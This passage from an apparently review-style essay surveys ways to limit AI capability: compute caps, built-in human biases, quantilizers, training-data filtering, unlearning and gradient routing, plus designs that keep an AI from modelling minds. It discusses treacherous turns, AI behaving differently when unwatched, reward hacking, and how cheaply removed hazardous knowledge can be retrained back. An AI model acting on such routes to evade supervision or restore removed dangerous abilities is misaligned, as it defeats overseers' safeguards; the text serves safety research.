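which is 10% for one attempt, 88% for twenty and 99% for forty-four. The weights are the same throughout. Real attempts are rarely independent, and many problems have no reliable checker, so actual gains are often smaller. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, got only slightly further in Anthropic's 2026 browser test when a program told it to keep trying.

A cap on operations per second would slow a system without changing what it can eventually solve. The operator could wait longer or run a hundred capped machines side by side. Trazzi and Yampolskiy list Bostrom's types of superintelligence, including one made of many smaller intellects working together, but their caps apply to a single machine. To ensure that a system cannot solve a task, a limit would have to cover the total computation spent on it, including computation by copies. Slowing a system does, however, give human supervisors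 time to notice what it is doing and stop it.

### Copying human biases

Hardware limits might make a system slow without making it think like a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) therefore recommend building in 14 human biases, which they expect to reduce the system's intelligence and prevent behaviour that might harm people. They give a reason for including each bias, but each could also do harm.

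| Bias | Intended benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Spoils a planned takeover | Spoils a planned vaccine trial |
| Bandwagon effect | The system adopts its group's shared values | The group may be a gang of fraudsters |
| Confirmation bias | It keeps finding reasons to help people | It keeps finding reasons for its mistakes |
| Conservatism | It keeps its initial values | Those values may be wrong |
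| Courtesy bias | It avoids offending anyone | It hides bad news |
| Functional fixedness | It uses objects only as people do | It can't improvise in an emergency |
| Information bias | It thinks more and avoids errors | It delays urgent decisions to collect useless data |
| Mere-exposure effect | It comes to like the people around it | It comes to like whatever it meets often |
| Omission bias | It ranks harmful acts far below inaction | It lets preventable harm happen |
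| Status quo bias | It prefers to change nothing | It leaves a bad situation alone |
| Authority bias | It shares conventional values | It trusts an impostor or a tyrant |
| System justification | It defends human values and avoids revolution | It defends an unjust regime |
| Processing difficulty effect | It prefers careful arguments to simple harmful actions | It prefers an elaborate error to a simple warning |
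| Spotlight effect | It behaves as if many people are watching | It takes more care to hide what it does |

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take and what it will cost. Building it into an AI would impair helpful plans as much as harmful ones, since the bias doesn't depend on the goal. It could also make a takeover attempt more likely. An overoptimistic system might make an attempt that a system with accurate estimates might have abandoned as hopeless, and it might cause a great deal of damage before it failed.

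Confirmation bias and conservatism entrench whatever the system starts with. Psychologists use "conservatism" for changing one's beliefs too little in response to evidence. Suppose a system is 90% sure that a certain practice is harmless, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the practice is harmful. The laws of probability reduce its confidence to

9 ÷ (9 + 20) ≈ 31%.

A conservative system that treats the evidence as only √20 times as likely ends up at 67% and probably continues. If its original belief was correct and the evidence misleading, conservatism protects it. The usefulness of the bias therefore depends on how good the initial beliefs and values are, and developers who could be sure of those would have much less need for biases. The bias would also make the developers' mistakes harder to correct. The paper concedes the same conflict with corrigibility for the ban on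 self-modification.

Two of the paper's recommendations conflict. One is to give the system a spotlight effect, which should make it overestimate how many people are observing it, so that it behaves the same with or without supervision. The other is to keep the system from knowing that anyone is observing it, so that supervisors can catch a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

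The biases towards inaction are easier to justify. An assistant that tidies files can usually do nothing safely, but it might delete the wrong folder if it acts, so omission and status quo bias would prevent more harm than they caused. The same biases would be dangerous in a system that controls a hospital ventilator. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some biases lead to irrational behaviour and that designers should add them with caution. They did not build or test a biased system. Their 2020 version keeps the storage cap but leaves out the list of biases.

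### A rival approach

In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) contrast artificial stupidity with an opposing approach they call "eternal creativity", which draws on the physicist David Deutsch's ideas about knowledge. They identify three differences between the two.

The approaches differ on which systems need special treatment. Artificial stupidity classifies systems by intelligence, with the important boundary at the human level. Eternal creativity classifies them by whether they can consciously create and understand explanations. Humans can, and Aliman and colleagues classed every AI system that existed when they wrote as unable to.

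Artificial stupidity restricts AI systems, whereas eternal creativity recommends making both people and machines more creative. Eternal creativity treats safety as a continuing effort to find and correct errors, since nobody can predict what a creator of new explanations will come up with. On this view, if an AI ever became able to create new explanations, people could not control it and would owe it rights equal to their own, though it might still agree on shared values with them.

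Finally, artificial stupidity involves tuning a machine's hardware to match the human brain, while eternal creativity depends only on what a system does, whatever it is made of. On the latter view, capping machines at human level is unnecessary because a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed and memory, and technology could give people more of both.

The rival approach has one clear advantage in that it doesn't depend on finding the right number of gigabytes, but its boundary is little help with present systems. If neither Qwen3.5-9B nor Claude Mythos 5.1 consciously understands explanations, both belong in the class that Aliman and colleagues call controllable, although only one of them has written hundreds of working browser exploits in tests. A regulator deciding which of the two to restrict still has to measure what they can do.

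### Satisficing

A designer might stop a system from choosing strange actions without reducing its speed or knowledge. This limit would resemble functional fixedness, the habit of using things only in the usual ways.

The simplest version is *satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon for accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficing investment program might look for any plan that earns at least 5% a year. It doesn't have to choose the plan that earns the most, which might involve crashing the market, but its goal doesn't rule that plan out, since a plan that earns 500% also earns at least 5%.

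It might also build another program that maximises profit, because a maximiser would very probably earn more than 5%. This point comes from *New paper* (2015), an article by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked. The article announces her quantilizer as a more precise form of satisficing.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer needs a utility function, which scores actions, and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human professional, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. When q is 1, it imitates the trusted source, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser among the actions the source might take.

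The point of this procedure is a guarantee about costs that the designer forgot to put in the utility function. Write γ(a) for the probability that the trusted source takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer gives a probability of zero to every action below the cut-off. The actions above it have a total probability of q under γ, so their probabilities have to be divided by q to add up to 1. An action exactly at the cut-off gets at most that much. For every action, then,

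Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. The derivation assumes nothing else about the cost, so the bound holds even if the utility function gives the most harmful actions high scores.

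Suppose that a human trader would choose among a million equally likely plans, and that exactly one of them crashes the market. The trader's risk of a crash is one in a million. If the crash also makes the most money, a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the best 10,000 plans, so its risk is

0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the trader's risk and a ten-thousandth of the maximiser's. If the crash plan ranked outside the top 1%, the quantilizer's risk would be zero. With q at one in a million, the bound rises to certainty and no longer guarantees anything.

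The same arithmetic makes exceptionally good actions unlikely. If the best of the million plans is brilliant and harmless, the quantilizer picks it only once in ten thousand tries. If medical researchers would propose a particular cure once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of proposing it. A quantilizer can reliably improve on a typical human choice, but it will very rarely produce something that almost no human would.

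No rule does better than a quantilizer if the designer knows only the average hidden harm of the trusted source's actions. To guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times that average, however harm is distributed across actions, a rule must never choose an action a with probability above γ(a)/q, where γ(a) is the probability that the trusted source chooses it. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within that limit by giving the highest-scoring actions the maximum allowed probability until the total reaches 1.

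*explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler procedure that is almost as good: sample N actions from the trusted source and take the best one. It has a similar guarantee, because it can only choose an action that appears in the sample, and the chance of that is at most N times γ(a). A sample of 100 therefore has the same upper bound on expected cost as q = 1%. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often add a related penalty for straying from the original model, but it limits the average departure and doesn't cap each action's probability separately.

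### A deficiency or a choice rule

Whether a quantilizer has a cognitive deficiency depends on its implementation. One version evaluates every action, identifies the best and picks at random from the top 1%. It can plan as well as a maximiser, so its only limit is its rule for choosing an action. Like machine C, which could add correctly but gave a wrong sum, it has an ability it doesn't use. Anyone who can reduce q, the fraction of actions it picks from, from 1% to nearly zero can turn it into a maximiser.

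The version that samples 100 actions never evaluates the rest, so it can miss the best plan. This is a real shortfall in planning, and removing it requires more than changing the sample size, because sampling a million actions takes 10,000 times as much computation as sampling 100. A hardware cap that does little by itself could therefore help enforce a limit on search, as long as nobody gives the system a more efficient way to find good plans.

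A quantilizer of either kind also looks irrational to an observer who assumes its utility function is complete, because it regularly passes over higher-scoring actions. The designer chose the rule because the utility function leaves something out, so always taking the highest-scoring action would be a mistake.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted source. If human traders crash the market in one plan out of a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 1% could crash it every time. Accurate prediction also limits the quantilizer, because a model that predicts exactly what a particular trader will do assigns nearly all the probability to one action and leaves almost nothing to choose from.

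A quantilizer's risk accumulates over repeated choices. If it runs a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catastrophe on each of 10,000 independent decisions, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with about 1% for the human it learned from. Choices that are dangerous only in combination are a bigger problem. Suppose three server settings are harmless separately but together leave the server open to attackers, and administrators choose each independently 1% of the time. Administrators would then choose all three one time in a million. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with q = 1% could choose all three every time. If it chose a complete configuration at once, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand, but the designer would need a trusted distribution over whole configurations.

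Taylor's rule addresses the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. A quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if its trusted source would hardly ever do so. MIRI says only that quantilizing can potentially avoid the problem, and this caution seems right. Programmers run optimisation software every day, so starting another optimiser may be an ordinary action for a quantilizer that imitates them.

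The proof also assumes that the hidden part of an action's value is a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the case where it can also be a benefit. If hidden benefits have an upper limit but hidden losses do not, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits do not, either maximising or imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. For example, suppose half of a person's usual actions do 1,000 units of unnoticed good and the other half do 1,000 units of unnoticed harm. The person's average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 50% might choose only from the harmful half. Many human actions have large and unforeseeable consequences, so this case could be common.

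Even when the guarantee holds, quantilizing may not be worth the risk. If imitating the trusted source loses up to 0.01 points on average through harms that the stated measure misses, a quantilizer with q = 10% may lose up to 0.1. Its worst-case average is better than imitation's only if the top tenth of actions score, on average, more than 0.09 points above the overall average on the stated measure.

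A designer can sometimes do without human examples. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees only a reward signal, which is wrong in some situations. Suppose 100 situations show a reward of at least 0.9, but five of these readings are false and the true reward there is zero. A maximiser heads for the highest reading, which may well be false. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there has an expected true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The argument is weaker when an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place, because it spends much of its time travelling between good situations.

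### Quantilizers in practice

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the agent's reward differed from the real aim. In the first, a car in a valley had to reach a finishing line quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player was rewarded with the ordinary game score, but the real aim included a penalty for a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901 recorded games for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Carey ranked these recordings by the flawed reward and built each quantilizer by training a network to imitate the highest-ranked ones.

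The maximisers scored well on the flawed reward in all three games and badly on the real aim. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player used the trick. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every game. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The theory's guarantee applies only to pinball, so the results don't follow the theory closely. One likely reason is that the networks only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem. The experiments support limiting optimisation when the reward is flawed, but give much less support to quantilizing over simply copying people.

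They also leave open how to build a quantilizer for harder tasks. In an exchange on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. In the same comment, the participant compares quantilizers with risk-averse AI systems, which still maximise expected utility but value each additional gain less than the last.

*When to use quantilization* lists the conditions a real task would have to meet. Doing better than a human by a small factor must be enough, and people must have put everything important into either the utility function or the demonstrations. The system must not make large, unnoticed benefits rarer, and the best ordinary actions must be enough of an improvement to justify departing from imitation. Sorting a company's invoices could plausibly meet these conditions, but a task that requires an idea no human would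 have does not meet the first.

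## Removing knowledge

A cap on storage limits how much a model can know, but not which subjects it knows. A developer worried about one dangerous subject can try to remove only that knowledge. In *data filtering*, the developer removes documents on the subject before training. In *unlearning*, the developer trains a finished model further until it stops giving the right answers on the subject. Much of the research concerns *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Using a detector to block requests, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.1, offers little protection for these models because users can run the weights without the detector.

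### Filtering the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a set of language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trying to keep most of them ignorant of biology that bears on weapons. Their target was the material behind WMDP-Bio, part of a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. (WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". Experts wrote fairly harmless questions on neighbouring topics, as a stand-in for knowledge too dangerous to test openly.) The filtering went in four steps:

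1. Llama 3.3 70B, an existing language model, read 15,231 papers on the target subject and picked out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After pruning, the blocklist had 6,178 terms.
2. A program searched every document for these terms. About 91.6% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of them and went straight through.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each flagged document was to be about the target subject. The researchers discarded those above a threshold.
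4. They trained new models from scratch on the rest, first on 500 billion *tokens* (word fragments) of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised material. The filtered models reread a little of the text, so that every model trained on the same total.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the specialised ones. The "weak" filter treats the web documents the same way but applies the classifier to the specialised ones, and discards only 4.96% of those. In one evaluation, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. Even the most demanding version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation, so the main drawback is that a developer has to train the model again.

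Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on WMDP-Bio, so O'Brien and colleagues used two cleaned-up versions. One keeps 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the choices alone. The other has 1,076 questions and compares how probable the model finds each answer separately, without ever showing it the choices together.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
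|---|---|---|---|
| Target subject, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target subject, choices scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing gets about 25%. Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing when it scored each answer separately, but only about half when the prompt listed the choices. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology, but the table can't show how much. The weak filter's higher general score comes almost entirely from one test of text comprehension, so it is little evidence that filtering makes models better.

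O'Brien and colleagues also had another model rewrite the target papers with errors, then mixed these false documents into the second stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the target subject. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

### Training the knowledge back in

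Somebody who has the weights can train the model on the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Further training on harmless text (Wikipedia articles) also left their scores on the target subject unchanged, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on that subject.

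Ten thousand steps cover 305 million tokens, which is only 0.055% of what the model originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount is small but argue that good text is scarce, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and really dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. The $50 estimate assumes that the attacker already has the text, so much of the filter's durability depends on how hard the removed documents are to find rather than on the model itself.

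Maiwald and colleagues tested the same safeguard on protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, the filter reduced the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on average for viral proteins and left it unchanged for others. But retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences, and predictions of mutation effects hardly got worse in two other virus families. Further training on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing even with the largest model.

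When the removed knowledge is publicly available, text for retraining the model is easy to find. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) filtered out most documents on the programming language Rust, leaving 3% of the usual share, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, against 76% for an unfiltered model at the same general level. On 212 small programming tasks, 18% of its attempts compiled, against 45%. When Marosi and Antal continued training it on the unfiltered text, it closed half the gap in predicting terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After further training equal to 13% of its original tokens, 37% of its attempts compiled, against 41% for the unfiltered model, which had also continued training.

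### Removed or only suppressed

Unlearning takes far less computation than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model. One method, *gradient ascent*, runs ordinary training in reverse on text about the target subject, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text. Another, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), came out with the WMDP benchmark in 2024. It pushes the model's internal activity on target text towards a random direction while keeping it steady on other text.

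Removing knowledge can make a model fail tests of that knowledge, but the effect tends not to last. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), evaluations by Deeb and Roger in 2024 found that retraining recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge at rates above 88%. Training on unrelated tasks can also restore it by accident. *Erase or Hide* (2025) found that unlearning creates new neurons that hide the target knowledge without erasing it.

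An unlearned model may recover a skill quickly only because capable models learn fast. To test this, Marosi and Antal compared unlearned models with models that scored equally low but had never learned the skill. They used small chess models, of 9.7 to 163 million parameters, and the skill was getting out of check. Some models learned it and then lost it, in most cases through unlearning. Others were trained on the same games but were never rewarded for predicting replies to check. From the same starting score, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as the models that had lost it needed to recover it.

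Marosi and Antal's most direct evidence comes from resuming training without rewarding correct replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent put 81% to 91% of their probability on legal escapes, counting only moves that escaped check or left the king in danger. Models that had never learned the skill barely changed. Nothing in those 12 steps taught the skill directly, so most of it must have survived the unlearning.

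The advantage was smaller in language models with 300 million parameters. Unlearning didn't reduce subject–verb agreement to the level of a model that had never practised it, and the never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the others. Subject–verb agreement occurs throughout English text, which may make it a poor candidate for removal by any method.

An unlearned model often resembles machine B in the example of Turing's sum, whose ability is blocked, while a filtered model is closer to machine A, which lacks the ability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true removal, where training has weakened the internal representation without deleting it. It classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

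Suppression can still be enough. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that some deployments only need the model not to reproduce the target knowledge under expected conditions. This is reasonable for a model that people can only use through its owner's website, where they can't retrain it, but suppression doesn't help if someone steals the weights.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents can discard a lot of useful text. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few French words. Removing every such document would have lost a great deal of English. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the related subject to keep. The model is never trained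 to predict medical words. In one version it still reads them, and in the other a placeholder replaces them.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, but removed less knowledge of biology. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on questions from other fields. Their answers to health questions that people type into search engines scored about ten times lower for correctness.

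Rathi and Radford also express the effect as wasted computation. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the 1.8-billion-parameter model's predictions of medical text with about 1/7000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than unfiltered ones, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to recognise such questions less well. Filtering out toxic language has worked less well, and two studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that it sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small part of the training text, whereas a tendency to be rude or compliant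 doesn't depend on any particular document. If so, filtering is much better suited to removing knowledge than to changing a model's character.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning. They removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text, which trained the model to be bad at medicine. The table gives their results for models with 1.03 billion parameters, as the increase in loss over an unfiltered model. Loss here measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

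| Method | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU damaged medical answers the most but was easy to undo, so the size of a deficiency is a poor predictor of how long it will last. Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone, but still only roughly 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

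"Catching up" here means only that a filtered model predicts the text of medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does. One filtered model did so after training on 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short book. It can't have learned much medicine from that, and probably learned mostly how medical articles are written. On medical questions, DETER still had an advantage over document filtering at the end of a much longer attack, but token filtering had matched DETER by then.

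### Whether scale helps the filter

Rathi and Radford found that filtering is more effective in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins. Marosi and Antal conclude that the missing knowledge becomes easier to add as a model improves. These findings can both be true despite seeming to conflict. An unfiltered model improves on the subject faster than a filtered one does, so the gap between them widens. But the filtered model also learns more about everything else, which makes the subject easier to learn once training includes the removed documents.

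Results differ on how the share of the original training needed for recovery changes with model size. The share fell with size in Rathi and Radford's language models but rose in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. The measure also matters for DETER, where the number of tokens needed to undo it rose fivefold from the smallest model to the largest but fell as a share of pretraining, from about 0.017% to 0.010%.

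The largest models in these filtering experiments had about 7 billion parameters. The trends may well continue in far larger systems, but these experiments don't show that they do.

### Weights that a developer can delete

A filter fails when it misses documents. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that reduces this risk by confining knowledge of a subject to one part of the network, which the developer then deletes. During training, a mask determines which weights each piece of text can change.

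Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that reserves a few weights in every layer. Text about the target subject changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text known to be harmless, the reserved weights are turned off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

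The method is most useful when some documents on a subject are unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the subject, they tend to absorb those documents too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. As they hid the labels of more Spanish stories, ordinary filtering quickly stopped working, while routing lost its effect more slowly. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, although the comparison covered only 8 to 64 million parameters.

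They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, routing removed more biology than filtering did, but it required 6% more computation. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology after routing, compared with 13 million after RMU. It also took 92 million after a strict filter, which removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, and 85 million after a filter for biology alone. Routing is therefore hardly more durable than filtering, but it tolerates bad labels better and has smaller side effects. It also gives the developer two models from one training run, since a trusted customer can have the version that still contains the reserved weights.

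*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to networks that are already trained. It uses *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Hazardous text trains only designated experts, which are switched off while general text trains the others. The hazardous knowledge that the other experts already hold should then decay for lack of use. This is riskier than keeping the knowledge out from the start, because knowledge that looks forgotten has often returned.

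### Lowered abilities in released models

According to O'Brien and colleagues, several large companies mention filtering harmful material from their training data, but none says precisely what it removed or how well this worked. Developers of biological models have been more open. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the public version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

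The clearest statement about deliberately reducing a general-purpose model's abilities concerns Claude Opus 4.7. In the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic says it experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities. The model also has separate safeguards that block cybersecurity requests. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the system card as showing that cyber ability stayed near that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, while the model improved overall. This could mean that the reduction worked, or that training happened to help other skills more. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the reduction could distinguish the two.

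For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a weaker method, leaving out training aimed at cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reports that the model's cyber ability rose anyway, as a by-product of its general improvement. In one set of tests, it found software flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, succeeding in 4 challenges compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Leaving out the training may have held back the most specialised part of the skill, but two separately built models can differ for many reasons.

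Anthropic similarly says in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is not optimised for cybersecurity and that any skill it has there probably comes from its general abilities. This matches what Marosi and Antal found with chess and Rust. A developer who wants a model that programs well but is bad at attacking software therefore has conflicting goals.

OpenAI's published measures mostly control access. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company screens cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and lifts those guardrails for defenders in one of its programmes. OpenAI also trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be better at such work. This training removed nothing from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose guardrails block requests that the model could otherwise answer.

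### Neighbouring knowledge

Subjects overlap, so removing one can damage knowledge of another. In every row of Glarou and Jaggi's results, a model that lost medicine also lost some biology, though less of it. More than half of the documents that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist flagged in one evaluation were off target, so a strong filter presumably discards a good deal of ordinary biology too. Average scores on broad tests can hide such losses. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a way to look for them. A program writes many questions close to the removed subject and discards any that the removed text would help to answer, so failures on the remaining questions indicate damage that the developer didn't intend.

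Some researchers fear this damage enough to reject erasure altogether. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker in front of them. Later training teaches the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. Much like machine C, the model keeps all of its knowledge and has a rule about when to use it. This approach might appeal to a company that controls the marker, but it would offer little protection once the weights were public.

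Filtering also leaves a model able to use the missing facts when they are supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking kept models from answering even when they were given the summary, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text.

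O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give the model a search tool can also search without the model. This is true for finding a fact, but a model that reads twenty papers and explains how they apply to the user's problem does more than a search engine, and filtering doesn't remove that ability. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by connecting the model to a library on the filtered subject only for trusted users.

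A gap in a model's knowledge is hardest to maintain when the model can fill it by itself. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games without checks, then tested them on the first check in games they had not seen. The models ranked the player's reply first among the legal moves in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. The models trained without checks evidently applied what they had learned about good moves in other positions.

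Knowledge of which moves are legal carried over less well. Marosi and Antal tested the same two moves in pairs of positions, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other, so a model that ignored the board could never get both right. Among models that had never seen a check, the smallest preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, while models trained on all games reached 93% or more. The larger model had inferred more of a rule that was missing from its training data. These models had at most 163 million parameters and the rule follows closely from the rest of the game, so the result doesn't settle how much virology a far more capable system could reconstruct, or whether truths can in general be rederived from one another.

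A developer could respond by filtering related knowledge too. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal stopped rewarding predictions in other positions where a careless move would expose the king. This reduced their estimate of the remaining training's contribution to the missing skill by 63%, about twice the reduction from the more effective of two random removals. However, a chess player needs to know how to handle those positions, so this filtering sacrifices useful knowledge, as does filtering biology to protect a gap in virology.

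## Keeping an AI from modelling minds or planning far ahead

*Deep Ignorance* and similar experiments filter out specialised subjects, such as virology, that most documents never mention. Some alignment researchers have considered a much larger gap, in which an AI would understand physics and engineering but know very little about people. Others want to limit how far ahead a system has reason to plan. Both limits are meant to make it harder for a capable system to deceive its supervisors, without anyone having to list the dangerous facts or plans in advance.

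### The behaviourist genie

*Behaviorist genie*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that understands objects and technology extremely well but models minds only through an approved class of simple models. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited commands. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who explained what people do without describing their mental states. An approved model might predict that people leave a building when an alarm rings, but contain nothing about what they believe or fear.

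Yudkowsky hoped that keeping an AI from modelling minds in detail would reduce several dangers. An AI with only a crude model of its programmers would find it hard to manipulate them. It would also be less likely to simulate people in enough detail for the simulations to suffer, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". If the restriction covered AI minds too, the system would have more trouble improving itself. It would also avoid modelling distant superintelligences, which Yudkowsky feared might influence any AI that predicted their threats. The restricted AI could still do important work. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions inventing nanotechnology as an example.

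The restriction would be hard to enforce. In one design, a self-modifying AI detects when a problem starts to involve minds and passes it to the approved models. The detector would have to catch indirect cases, such as predicting traffic, which depends on what drivers decide. To rule out mind crime, the designers would also need a test that rejects every computation that might be a person but allows enough others for the AI to work. Another design uses fixed, known algorithms with little ability to model people. Human monitors might approve each new topic, but they couldn't keep up with a system that raised one every second.

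Even a working genie would leave most of the control problem unsolved. It would still need to be corrigible, and it couldn't do much to help its developers work out what people value. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that people were very unlikely to accept such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He argued that an AI that developers can control only until it starts thinking about people has a deep fault that will probably cause trouble some other way.

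That objection is strongest when the system has harmful aims. But a system can also mislead people without such aims, because misleading answers earned better ratings in training. A poor understanding of people might help prevent that.

### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a broader case, asking for more practical research on AGI that works without human models. They used the term for representations of how people evaluate things, such as a network that predicts whether somebody would approve of an outcome. Approval can differ from what people would want if they thought about it for long enough.

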